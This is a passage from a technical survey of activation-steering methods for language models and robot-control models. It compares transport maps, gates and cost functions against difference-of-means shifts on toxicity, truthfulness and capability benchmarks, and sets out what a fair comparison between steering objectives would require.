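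These experiments compare the sharp plan only with a blurred one. They don't test sending each toxic cluster to its nearest non-toxic cluster, which requires no transport problem to be solved and might work just as well. Makarov also chose the settings using the same 3,000 prompts as the final tests, which may exaggerate the sharper maps' advantage. However, their advantage on toxicity held in 27 of 28 further comparisons across layers, random starts and compressed versions of the models.

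### Steering quantized models

Many deployed models are quantized, meaning they store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the activations, so a steering map fitted on the original model might not suit the quantized one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4).

The identity helps predict how quantization affects clustered maps. If the routing weights stay near the cluster weights, the average move follows the difference of means, so quantization should change both by about the same amount. At the default bandwidth, refitting on the 4-bit model changed the average move by 11% to 13% of its length, and the difference of means by almost the same amount. The 8-bit format changed the average move by 2% to 3%. Without the cluster weights in the routing, the average move need not follow the difference of means, and a new random start for k-means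 alone changed it by 12% to 29%.

At strength 3, the 32-cluster map still removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity on quantized models. It left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the plain shift on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Engineers may not need to refit the map after quantization. On the 4-bit models, a map fitted on the original model did not leave significantly more toxicity than a refitted one, and the intervals rule out an increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that the plain shift leaves. Quantizing Granite to 4 bits made it 12% more toxic without steering.

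### A bridge between distributions on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (July 2026) makes the direction of the edit depend on the activation without using clusters. Its method, COBRAS, changes each activation's direction but keeps its length, so activations move on the surface of a sphere. This is a reasonable approximation in the four models tested, where the length of the last token's activation varies by 2.5% to 7.3% around its average within a layer.

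COBRAS is based on the Schrödinger bridge. An ordinary transport plan specifies where each activation ends up, while a Schrödinger bridge is a distribution over whole paths. The paths' starting points must follow the source distribution, and their end points must follow the target distribution. Of all path distributions that meet these conditions, the bridge has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from undirected random motion. Matching starting points to end points is again an entropy-regularized transport problem, now with the squared angle between two activations as the cost. COBRAS solves it with Sinkhorn iterations over all recorded examples.

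To steer a new activation, COBRAS averages the directions towards the target examples and subtracts the average of the directions towards the source examples. The weights in both averages depend on the fitted plan and on how close each example is. COBRAS then moves the activation along the sphere in ten small steps, recalculating the direction after each one. The steps are shorter for activations that already point towards the target. The procedure is only loosely related to the bridge, because separate rules set the step lengths. Nothing guarantees that the edited activations will have the target distribution.

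A support gate decides whether to steer at all. It scores how unfamiliar the prompt's last activation is compared with the recorded examples, and ranks the score against a set of reference prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts that are more familiar than the new one, the gate multiplies the strength by

min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − c))

where c is a chosen cut-off. With c = 0.8, a prompt less familiar than 90% of the reference prompts gets half the usual strength, and one less familiar than all of them gets no steering.

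The main comparison leaves the gate off. It covers seven other methods on Falcon-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows some results for two models. "True and informative" is the share of TruthfulQA answers that meet both conditions, and toxicity is the average score from Perspective API.

| Method | Mistral-7B: true and informative | Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B: true and informative | Toxicity |
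|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.9% | 0.207 | 43.0% | 0.218 |
| Difference of means (CAA) | 63.2% | 0.167 | 61.0% | 0.152 |
| Affine map from *Representation Surgery* | 41.6% | 0.192 | 52.8% | 0.198 |
| Linear-AcT | 42.7% | 0.189 | 51.0% | 0.199 |
| ODESteer (several steps, fitted direction) | 65.2% | 0.101 | 62.5% | 0.124 |
| SphericalSteer (rotation towards one direction) | 60.8% | 0.099 | 63.5% | 0.123 |
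| COBRAS | 66.4% | 0.096 | 68.1% | 0.107 |

COBRAS had the best average on both measures, with a small lead on Mistral. It also had the highest truthfulness score on the other two models and the lowest toxicity on Qwen. On Falcon, the difference of means gave lower toxicity than COBRAS (0.076 against 0.138), but it raised the perplexity of the text from 15 to 76.

The plain shift beats both earlier transport maps by a wide margin in this table. However, the researchers tuned the plain shift's strength, and their published strength search does not include the two maps. The margin may therefore reflect tuning more than the methods.

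### The gate protects other abilities

Without its gate, COBRAS has severe side effects. The researchers fitted several methods on TruthfulQA and then tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also built a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It only measures the distance from the prompt's activation to its 32nd-nearest source example and needs no transport plan.

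| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.7% | 61.6% | 43.0% |
| Difference of means | 15.8% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| Difference of means, simple gate | 48.9% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 1.0% | 45.5% | 63.5% |
| SphericalSteer, simple gate | 47.3% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| COBRAS, no gate | 1.3% | 48.5% | 68.1% |
| COBRAS, simple gate | 47.7% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
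| COBRAS, support gate | 48.6% | 61.6% | 64.8% |

Ungated COBRAS almost eliminates the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, while a plain shift with the simple gate preserves it. With the same gate on both, COBRAS scores five points higher than the plain shift on TruthfulQA. The simple gate is sensitive to its calibration. Loosening its distance threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile reduced the GSM8K score with COBRAS from 47.5% to 11.6%. The support gate was less sensitive. Raising its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced the score from 49.7% to 43.6%.

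An ablation suggests that the transport plan contributes little to COBRAS's steering direction. When the researchers weighted all examples equally in the source and target averages, the share of true and informative answers fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%, and the GSM8K score did not fall. With equal weights, COBRAS moves away from the average source direction and towards the average target direction, which is close to a difference of means on a sphere.

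Other components mattered more. Removing the rule that shortens the steps for well-aligned activations halved the score to 34.3%, mainly because the answers became uninformative. Removing the rule while keeping the average step length the same lowered it to 50.4%. Replacing angles with ordinary distances lowered the score to 61.5% and cut the GSM8K score to 15.1%, because the gate then let through many more mathematics prompts.

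COBRAS makes generation about 32% slower in its standard form. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps instead of ten reduces the slowdown to 7% but lowers the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points. Fitting compares every source example with every target example, so memory becomes a problem with about 100,000 examples on each side.

### Transport in robot-control models

*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane et al., 2026) applies transport to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Both models it steers have a vision-language part, which interprets the scene, and an action part, which refines random noise into movements over ten steps. The aim is to change how the robot performs a task, such as how fast its arm moves, without making it fail.

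Unlike toxicity, speed is directly measurable from each predicted movement. To slow the robot down, DiMaS takes the activations behind the fastest quarter of movements as the source and those behind the slowest quarter as the target. It computes a transport plan between the two sets for each refinement step at one late layer of the action part, again using a form of Sinkhorn iteration. A linear classifier then checks each new activation, and DiMaS edits only those that resemble the source.

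The plan covers only recorded activations, so DiMaS finds the recorded source activation nearest to the new one and looks up its destination. It then moves the new activation part of the way there, normally half. CHaRS adds a shift, which preserves whatever distinguishes an activation from its neighbours, whereas a full move in DiMaS would replace the activation with a destination computed for another one. This replacement may explain why full moves often made tasks fail. On the larger model, π0.5, the success rate fell only at strengths above 0.5, while the smaller SmolVLA lost reliability at lower strengths.

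In a simulator of household tasks, DiMaS could speed up or slow down the arm on both models while largely preserving success. On a set of longer tasks, slowing the arm reduced the success rate from 96% to 90%. Changing how far the arm moves vertically worked on π0.5 but reduced success more. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since an arm that stays low cannot lift an object into a basket.

The baselines were a difference of means, a shift along a direction that predicts speed, and instructions such as "Do this slowly." They often had no significant effect, or changed speed in the same direction whether the aim was to raise or lower it. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that a fixed direction is inadequate here, and they show that the fast and slow activations form clouds of different shapes. But they tested the difference of means only in the vision-language part of the model, whereas DiMaS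 acts in the action part. A linear classifier separated fast from slow activations with at most 87% accuracy in the vision-language part, compared with nearly 100% in the later refinement steps of the action part. They did apply the speed-predicting shift in the action part, where it was also unreliable, and this gives some support to their conclusion. Applying a difference of means at the same layer as DiMaS would directly test what transport adds.

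The learned maps carried over to new tasks better for slowing down than for speeding up. A map for slowing π0.5 had a significant effect on tasks left out of the fitting. A map for speeding it up, fitted on a different group of tasks, had no significant effect on two of the three groups tested. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that the robot already slows down to grasp and place objects, so slower movement reinforces what the model already tends to do.

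## Whether the smallest movement does the least damage

Shorter moves were safer in DiMaS, and a similar idea lies behind least-cost transport in general. If two edits produce the same behaviour, the one that moves activations less should do less harm to the model's other abilities. This argument relies on four premises:

1. The source and target examples differ only in the behaviour that steering should change.
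2. If the edited activations match the target distribution, later layers receive familiar inputs.
3. The distance an activation moves is a good measure of the effect on the model's output.
4. An edit that moves source activations only a little also does little harm on other inputs.

### Unintended differences between the example sets

The transport constraint applies to every feature of the target activations, including those unrelated to the behaviour. Bartoszcze and colleagues give two examples of how steering can change the wrong feature. A direction that correlates with non-toxic answers may also correlate with avoiding controversial topics, so steering along it could make a model censor worthwhile discussions. If the truthful examples are mostly simple sentences, steering may make the model write simply rather than truthfully.

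Matching the target distribution more closely can make this worse. Suppose one neuron responds to political content. Its values on toxic comments average 2, with a standard deviation of 2. On the non-toxic examples, which are mostly recipes, they average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A plain shift moves a value of 6, from a strongly political comment, to 4. The Gaussian map also shrinks the spread to a quarter, so it moves the same value to 1. The Gaussian map matches the target better but removes more of the political content.

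One remedy is to build both sets from the same mix of topics and styles, as SAKE does by running each prompt with and without an instruction. Another is to give more weight to the examples that best express the behaviour, which *Steering by Influence* tested in October 2026. For each concept, the researchers prepared short prompts with two possible endings, only one of which expresses the concept. They then used an influence function to estimate how much the model's preference for that ending would rise if a given example counted for more in training. The estimate uses the curvature of the model's loss to discount parameter changes that would strongly alter the model's predictions on ordinary text, here 100 Wikipedia extracts.

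Each example gets a separate score at every layer, and these scores are its weights in the transport problem. The researchers added the weights to Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The table shows their toxicity results at strength 1, with the weights applied to the toxic examples.

| Model and method | Toxic, by a judge model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | 34.4% | 32.30 | 55.0% |
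| Linear-AcT | 8.3% | 32.43 | 52.4% |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 51.60 | 43.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 32.44 | 52.0% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 34.57 | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unsteered | 26.8% | 24.20 | 56.2% |
| Linear-AcT | 25.7% | 26.07 | 51.7% |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 17.7% | 34.74 | 27.6% |
| LinEAS | 10.1% | 25.51 | 55.4% |
| LinEAS, weighted | 5.2% | 25.06 | 55.4% |

With LinEAS, the weights cut the remaining toxicity by about half on Llama and by four fifths on Gemma, without lowering MMLU scores. With Linear-AcT they also reduced toxicity, but Llama's MMLU score fell almost to the level of guessing, possibly because putting most of the weight on a few toxic examples narrows the source distribution and makes the fitted lines steeper. The weights also did harm when the aim was to add a topic to the text. On Gemma, weighted Linear-AcT raised the share of texts with the topic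 only from 70.8% to 72.1%, while MMLU fell from 46.6% to 26.7%.

The LinEAS results suggest that some differences between the example sets are not worth matching. But every method ran at strength 1, and the researchers leave comparisons at equal perplexity or capability to future work. Unweighted LinEAS at a higher strength might have done as well.

### Familiar inputs for later layers

Later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, so they may mishandle other activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds this idea into a model of steering in which activations for inputs the language model handles well lie near a low-dimensional surface. The paper assumes that capability declines as steering pushes activations away from this surface.

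Attention combines tokens, so an exact match would have to cover whole sequences of activations. In practice, transport maps match much less, such as each neuron's average over the tokens in a sentence. Suppose a neuron is 0 on half the tokens of every non-toxic sentence and 10 on the other half, so each sentence averages 5. If the neuron is always 3 on toxic text, adding 2 matches the averages exactly but gives every token the value 5, which never occurs in non-toxic text.

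*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one way unfamiliar activations can do harm, which is by activating hidden pathways that a network may contain but that natural activations leave inactive. For example, suppose two neurons always have equal values in the target, between −2 and 2, and a later unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 2). The unit always outputs 0 on natural target activations. A map that matches each neuron separately can produce the pair (2, −2), for which the unit outputs 2. The paper also identifies harmless departures from the natural distribution, so an unfamiliar activation is not proof of damage.

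It is unclear how much steered activations differ from natural ones. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce, and extends the result to difference-of-means vectors. However, the theorem concerns exact equality, so it also covers activations that differ only slightly from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far edits moved activations in Gemma 3. Edited activations were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 that covers 90% of natural pairs. Their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, compared with at least 0.997 for 95% of natural pairs. These edits were mild, but vectors with thousands of numbers can also differ in ways that length and angle don't measure.

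Inserting an activation that the model produces naturally can also have almost no effect. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) took the activation that a model computes when it performs a task naturally and inserted it at a single layer. This produced less than 2% of the reference effect, which is the improvement from also replacing the activations at all the remaining layers. Steering vectors as long as the natural change were similarly ineffective. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model, where they produced 54% of the reference effect, and 26 times as long in a Llama model, where they produced 82%.

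Shih and colleagues selected only two combinations of model and task. In such cases, a transport map applied at one layer with strength 1 would move activations to the target distribution but barely change the model's behaviour. AcT may work at that strength partly because it edits many layers.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that natural activations lie in separate regions, or basins, and proposes that later layers pull a slightly displaced activation back into its basin. If so, steering would work only when it moves an activation across a boundary, and its effect would not grow steadily with the distance moved.

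A further problem is that a transport map at partial strength can leave activations where natural ones don't occur, even if both ends of the move are natural. At strength 0.5, the map stops halfway along a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving activations along a curved surface fitted to the data gave outputs closer to the model's natural ones than moving them in a straight line. If the days formed a circle, the midpoint between two opposite days would be the centre, where there are no natural activations.

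### Directions that detect a behaviour but suppress it

Moving activations towards the target can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed a difference of means for individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step. They looked for vectors that distinguish text with a concept from text without it but weaken the concept when added to the activations.

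Inverted vectors, which detect a concept but steer the model away from it when added, were found for all five concepts tested, including truthfulness and refusal, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. One vector detected wealth-seeking in Qwen with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. The 45 cases do not show how common the problem is, because they are the three strongest inverted vectors for each model and concept.

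Inverted vectors also make the activations at later heads look more like those from text without the concept. Torop and colleagues used this effect to test whether a vector is inverted without generating any text, and the test classified 81% of 90 vectors correctly. They then applied it to inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that detect a concept best. Reversing the vectors flagged as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

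At an inverted head, adding the difference of means moves the activations closer to the target distribution but the output further from the target behaviour. The transport definition still requires that move. Torop and colleagues tested only additive vectors and left affine maps to future work, so it is not known how often transport maps also push the output away from the target behaviour.

### Distance and effect on the output

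Squared Euclidean distance makes a movement of a given length equally costly in every direction. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive a different cost from the model itself. For a small movement δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is approximately

½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

J describes how a small change at the edited layer alters the final layer's activation, and H describes how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in that final activation.

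Suppose there are two directions and G is diagonal, with entries of 1 and 0.01. Moving an activation by 1 changes the output by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second, so two movements of the same length differ in effect by a factor of 100.

The shortest edit can then be a poor choice. If the strength of a behaviour is the sum of the two coordinates, and steering should raise it by 1, the two costs lead to different edits:

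| Edit | Movement | Length | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.126 |
| Least change in output | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The second edit is 40% longer but changes the output only about a twenty-fifth as much.

Steering is supposed to change the output, so Wang and colleagues measured the change in unrelated tokens separately. They steered three models towards different verb forms, such as "runs" instead of "run". For each sentence, they adjusted every method's strength until the desired form had the same share of the probability, then compared how much each method changed the unrelated tokens. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's change to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack.

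| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Affine method from *Representation Surgery* | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| FishBack's procedure with Euclidean distance | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row isolates the effect of the cost function, because the rest of the procedure stays the same. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through these models, the advantage over Euclidean distance was no longer significant.

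The method from *Representation Surgery* has a higher ratio than the plain shift in all three models, so these results give no evidence that matching covariances protects unrelated predictions. But each ratio covers a slightly different set of sentences. Wang and colleagues also describe all the baselines as fixed directions, so they may not have applied the full affine map. They report no tests of knowledge or reasoning.

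FishBack fixes the change in a concept and leaves the distribution of the edited activations free. Transport constrains that distribution, so a better cost function can help less. Shifting every activation by the same vector minimizes the cost of matching means, however the directions are weighted. In AcT's per-neuron maps, preserving the order of the values is optimal for every convex cost function. The choice of cost function matters only for maps that edit whole vectors and can satisfy the constraint in more than one way. *Steering by Influence* uses curvature only to weight the examples, so it does not test a different cost function.

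Movement can also be measured by angle instead of distance. Normalization rescales a vector before the attention and feed-forward steps of a layer process it, so its direction should matter more than its length. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) moves it by 5 without changing its direction. Rotating (3, 4) by 60 degrees also moves it by 5. Euclidean distance gives both edits the same cost, whereas an angle-based cost, like the one COBRAS uses, counts only the rotation. But it treats all rotations of the same size as equally harmful.

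Several other results support a transport cost that depends on direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures how far an edit moves activations along directions other than the intended one. On six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was below −0.9. However, if the edits differed mainly in strength, plain distance might have correlated just as well.

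*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the behaviour pairs it tested. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Estimating how later layers transform a direction predicted side effects better. Among the largest predicted side effects, this method correctly forecast whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

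Side effects can be helpful. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. An edit and its reverse have the same length and the same value under FishBack's formula, so neither measure distinguishes an improvement from a loss.

### Inputs that needed no change

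A map with a low transport cost can still do great harm on inputs outside the source distribution, because the cost ignores those inputs. Without a retention penalty, preventing this harm requires a separate rule for when to steer.

Yang and colleagues show how much the input can matter. They steered Gemma-2-2B towards various concepts, once with English prompts and once with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how AxBench's three ratings, each on a scale from 0 to 2, changed relative to the unsteered model in the same language.

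| Method | Concept gain: English | Other languages | Relevance loss: English | Other languages | Fluency loss: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Difference-of-means steering adds the same vector in every language, so it moves activations equally far. The concept gain is also the same, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than double from one language to another.

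A rule for when to steer can also select the wrong tokens. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* edits a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B, many neutral tokens fell on that side, so the method steered harmless inputs and MMLU accuracy dropped sharply. MMLU was more sensitive to steering than the study's two tests of open-ended answers.

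A simpler rule is to steer only the prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector to add to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. They don't edit the answer's tokens, although attention still brings in information from the edited prompt tokens. They compared this with a vector added to every token of the prompt and the answer. Both vectors steer towards concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers kept applying them while the models took short versions of MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. The steering score is AxBench's overall score, measured on the mathematics prompts.

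| Method | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU | GSM8K | Steering | Qwen2.5-32B: MMLU | GSM8K | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 79.0% | – | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 53.7% | 61.0% | 1.03 | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 41.5% | 10.7% | 0.66 | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 52.9% | 50.5% | 0.36 | 58.4% | 78.2% | 1.04 |

On Qwen, the prompt-only vector does better on all three measures. On Gemma, it preserves much more accuracy, but its steering score is about half as high, so part of the benefit may come from weaker steering. Some loss is unavoidable when a model has to mention a bridge while solving equations, and even prompting lowers the scores.

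Bao and colleagues had to train a vector specifically for the prompt, because a vector designed for every token, including a difference of means, can't simply be reused there. The transport cost does not capture this difference, because it averages over activations without counting how many tokens of an answer an edit affects.

Applying the vector to every token lowers accuracy much more on GSM8K than on MMLU in both models. This is probably because MMLU only requires choosing among four options, while a GSM8K mathematics problem requires many correct steps, and the edit can disrupt any of them.

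Measures of fluency can also underestimate the damage. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge an argument by its logical form instead of its content. Perplexity stayed nearly the same at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 and rose significantly only from about 0.8. But performance on factual questions declined sharply as steering suppressed the content, while performance on formal logic often held up better. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models towards particular human values, calls a rise in perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05 minimal, but this 15% increase is three times the limit that Fereidouni and colleagues allow.

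### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of transport with regularized reconstruction is fair only if both methods change behaviour by the same amount. Researchers can run each method at many strengths and compare side effects where the behaviour scores match, as Wang and colleagues did for verb forms and Makarov did for toxicity. Researchers should also report how often each method reaches the required score. Wang and colleagues drop a sentence from a comparison if either method fails to reach that score, which can favour a method that fails on difficult sentences. Many published differences are also too small to rank two methods, given the sample sizes. With 1,000 prompts, a toxicity rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

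Both methods also need the same examples, layers and token positions. *Steering by Influence* found that leaving the first and last layers unedited weakened steering but improved perplexity and MMLU, so an effect of layer choice could be mistaken for an effect of the objective. A retention penalty uses control examples that a plain transport map doesn't, so the transport method should get a gate trained on the same controls. Otherwise, the comparison will mainly measure the value of the extra data.

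The capability tests should use inputs unrelated to the behaviour, with the method active as it would be in deployment. They should include questions that need long answers, such as mathematics problems, as well as multiple-choice questions. The comparison should also include a difference of means, to show whether either objective improves on a plain shift.

Yang and colleagues come close to this design. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with the same training examples, mostly at the same layer. For methods with adjustable strength, they plotted the concept score against an average of eleven side effects, which covered knowledge, mathematics, language quality and safety. Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. The all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept score by 1.20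 and 1.30 points on the two models, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 on a normalized scale. Methods that train their edits generally had a better tradeoff than methods that compute them directly from activations.

The 23 methods include the difference of means and sparse autoencoder features, but not AcT, LinEAS, CHaRS, or the target-fitting methods LoRRA and RMU.

No study appears to compare transport with regularized reconstruction under all of these conditions. FishBack matches the change in behaviour, but the trained method in its comparison, ReFT, is not a reconstruction method. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compares LinEAS with AlphaSteer at a limited loss of capability, but LinEAS does not minimize movement and AlphaSteer has no retention penalty. A direct test would fit the same kind of affine map at the same layers with the same control examples, once by least-cost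 transport with a gate and once by target fitting with a retention penalty.
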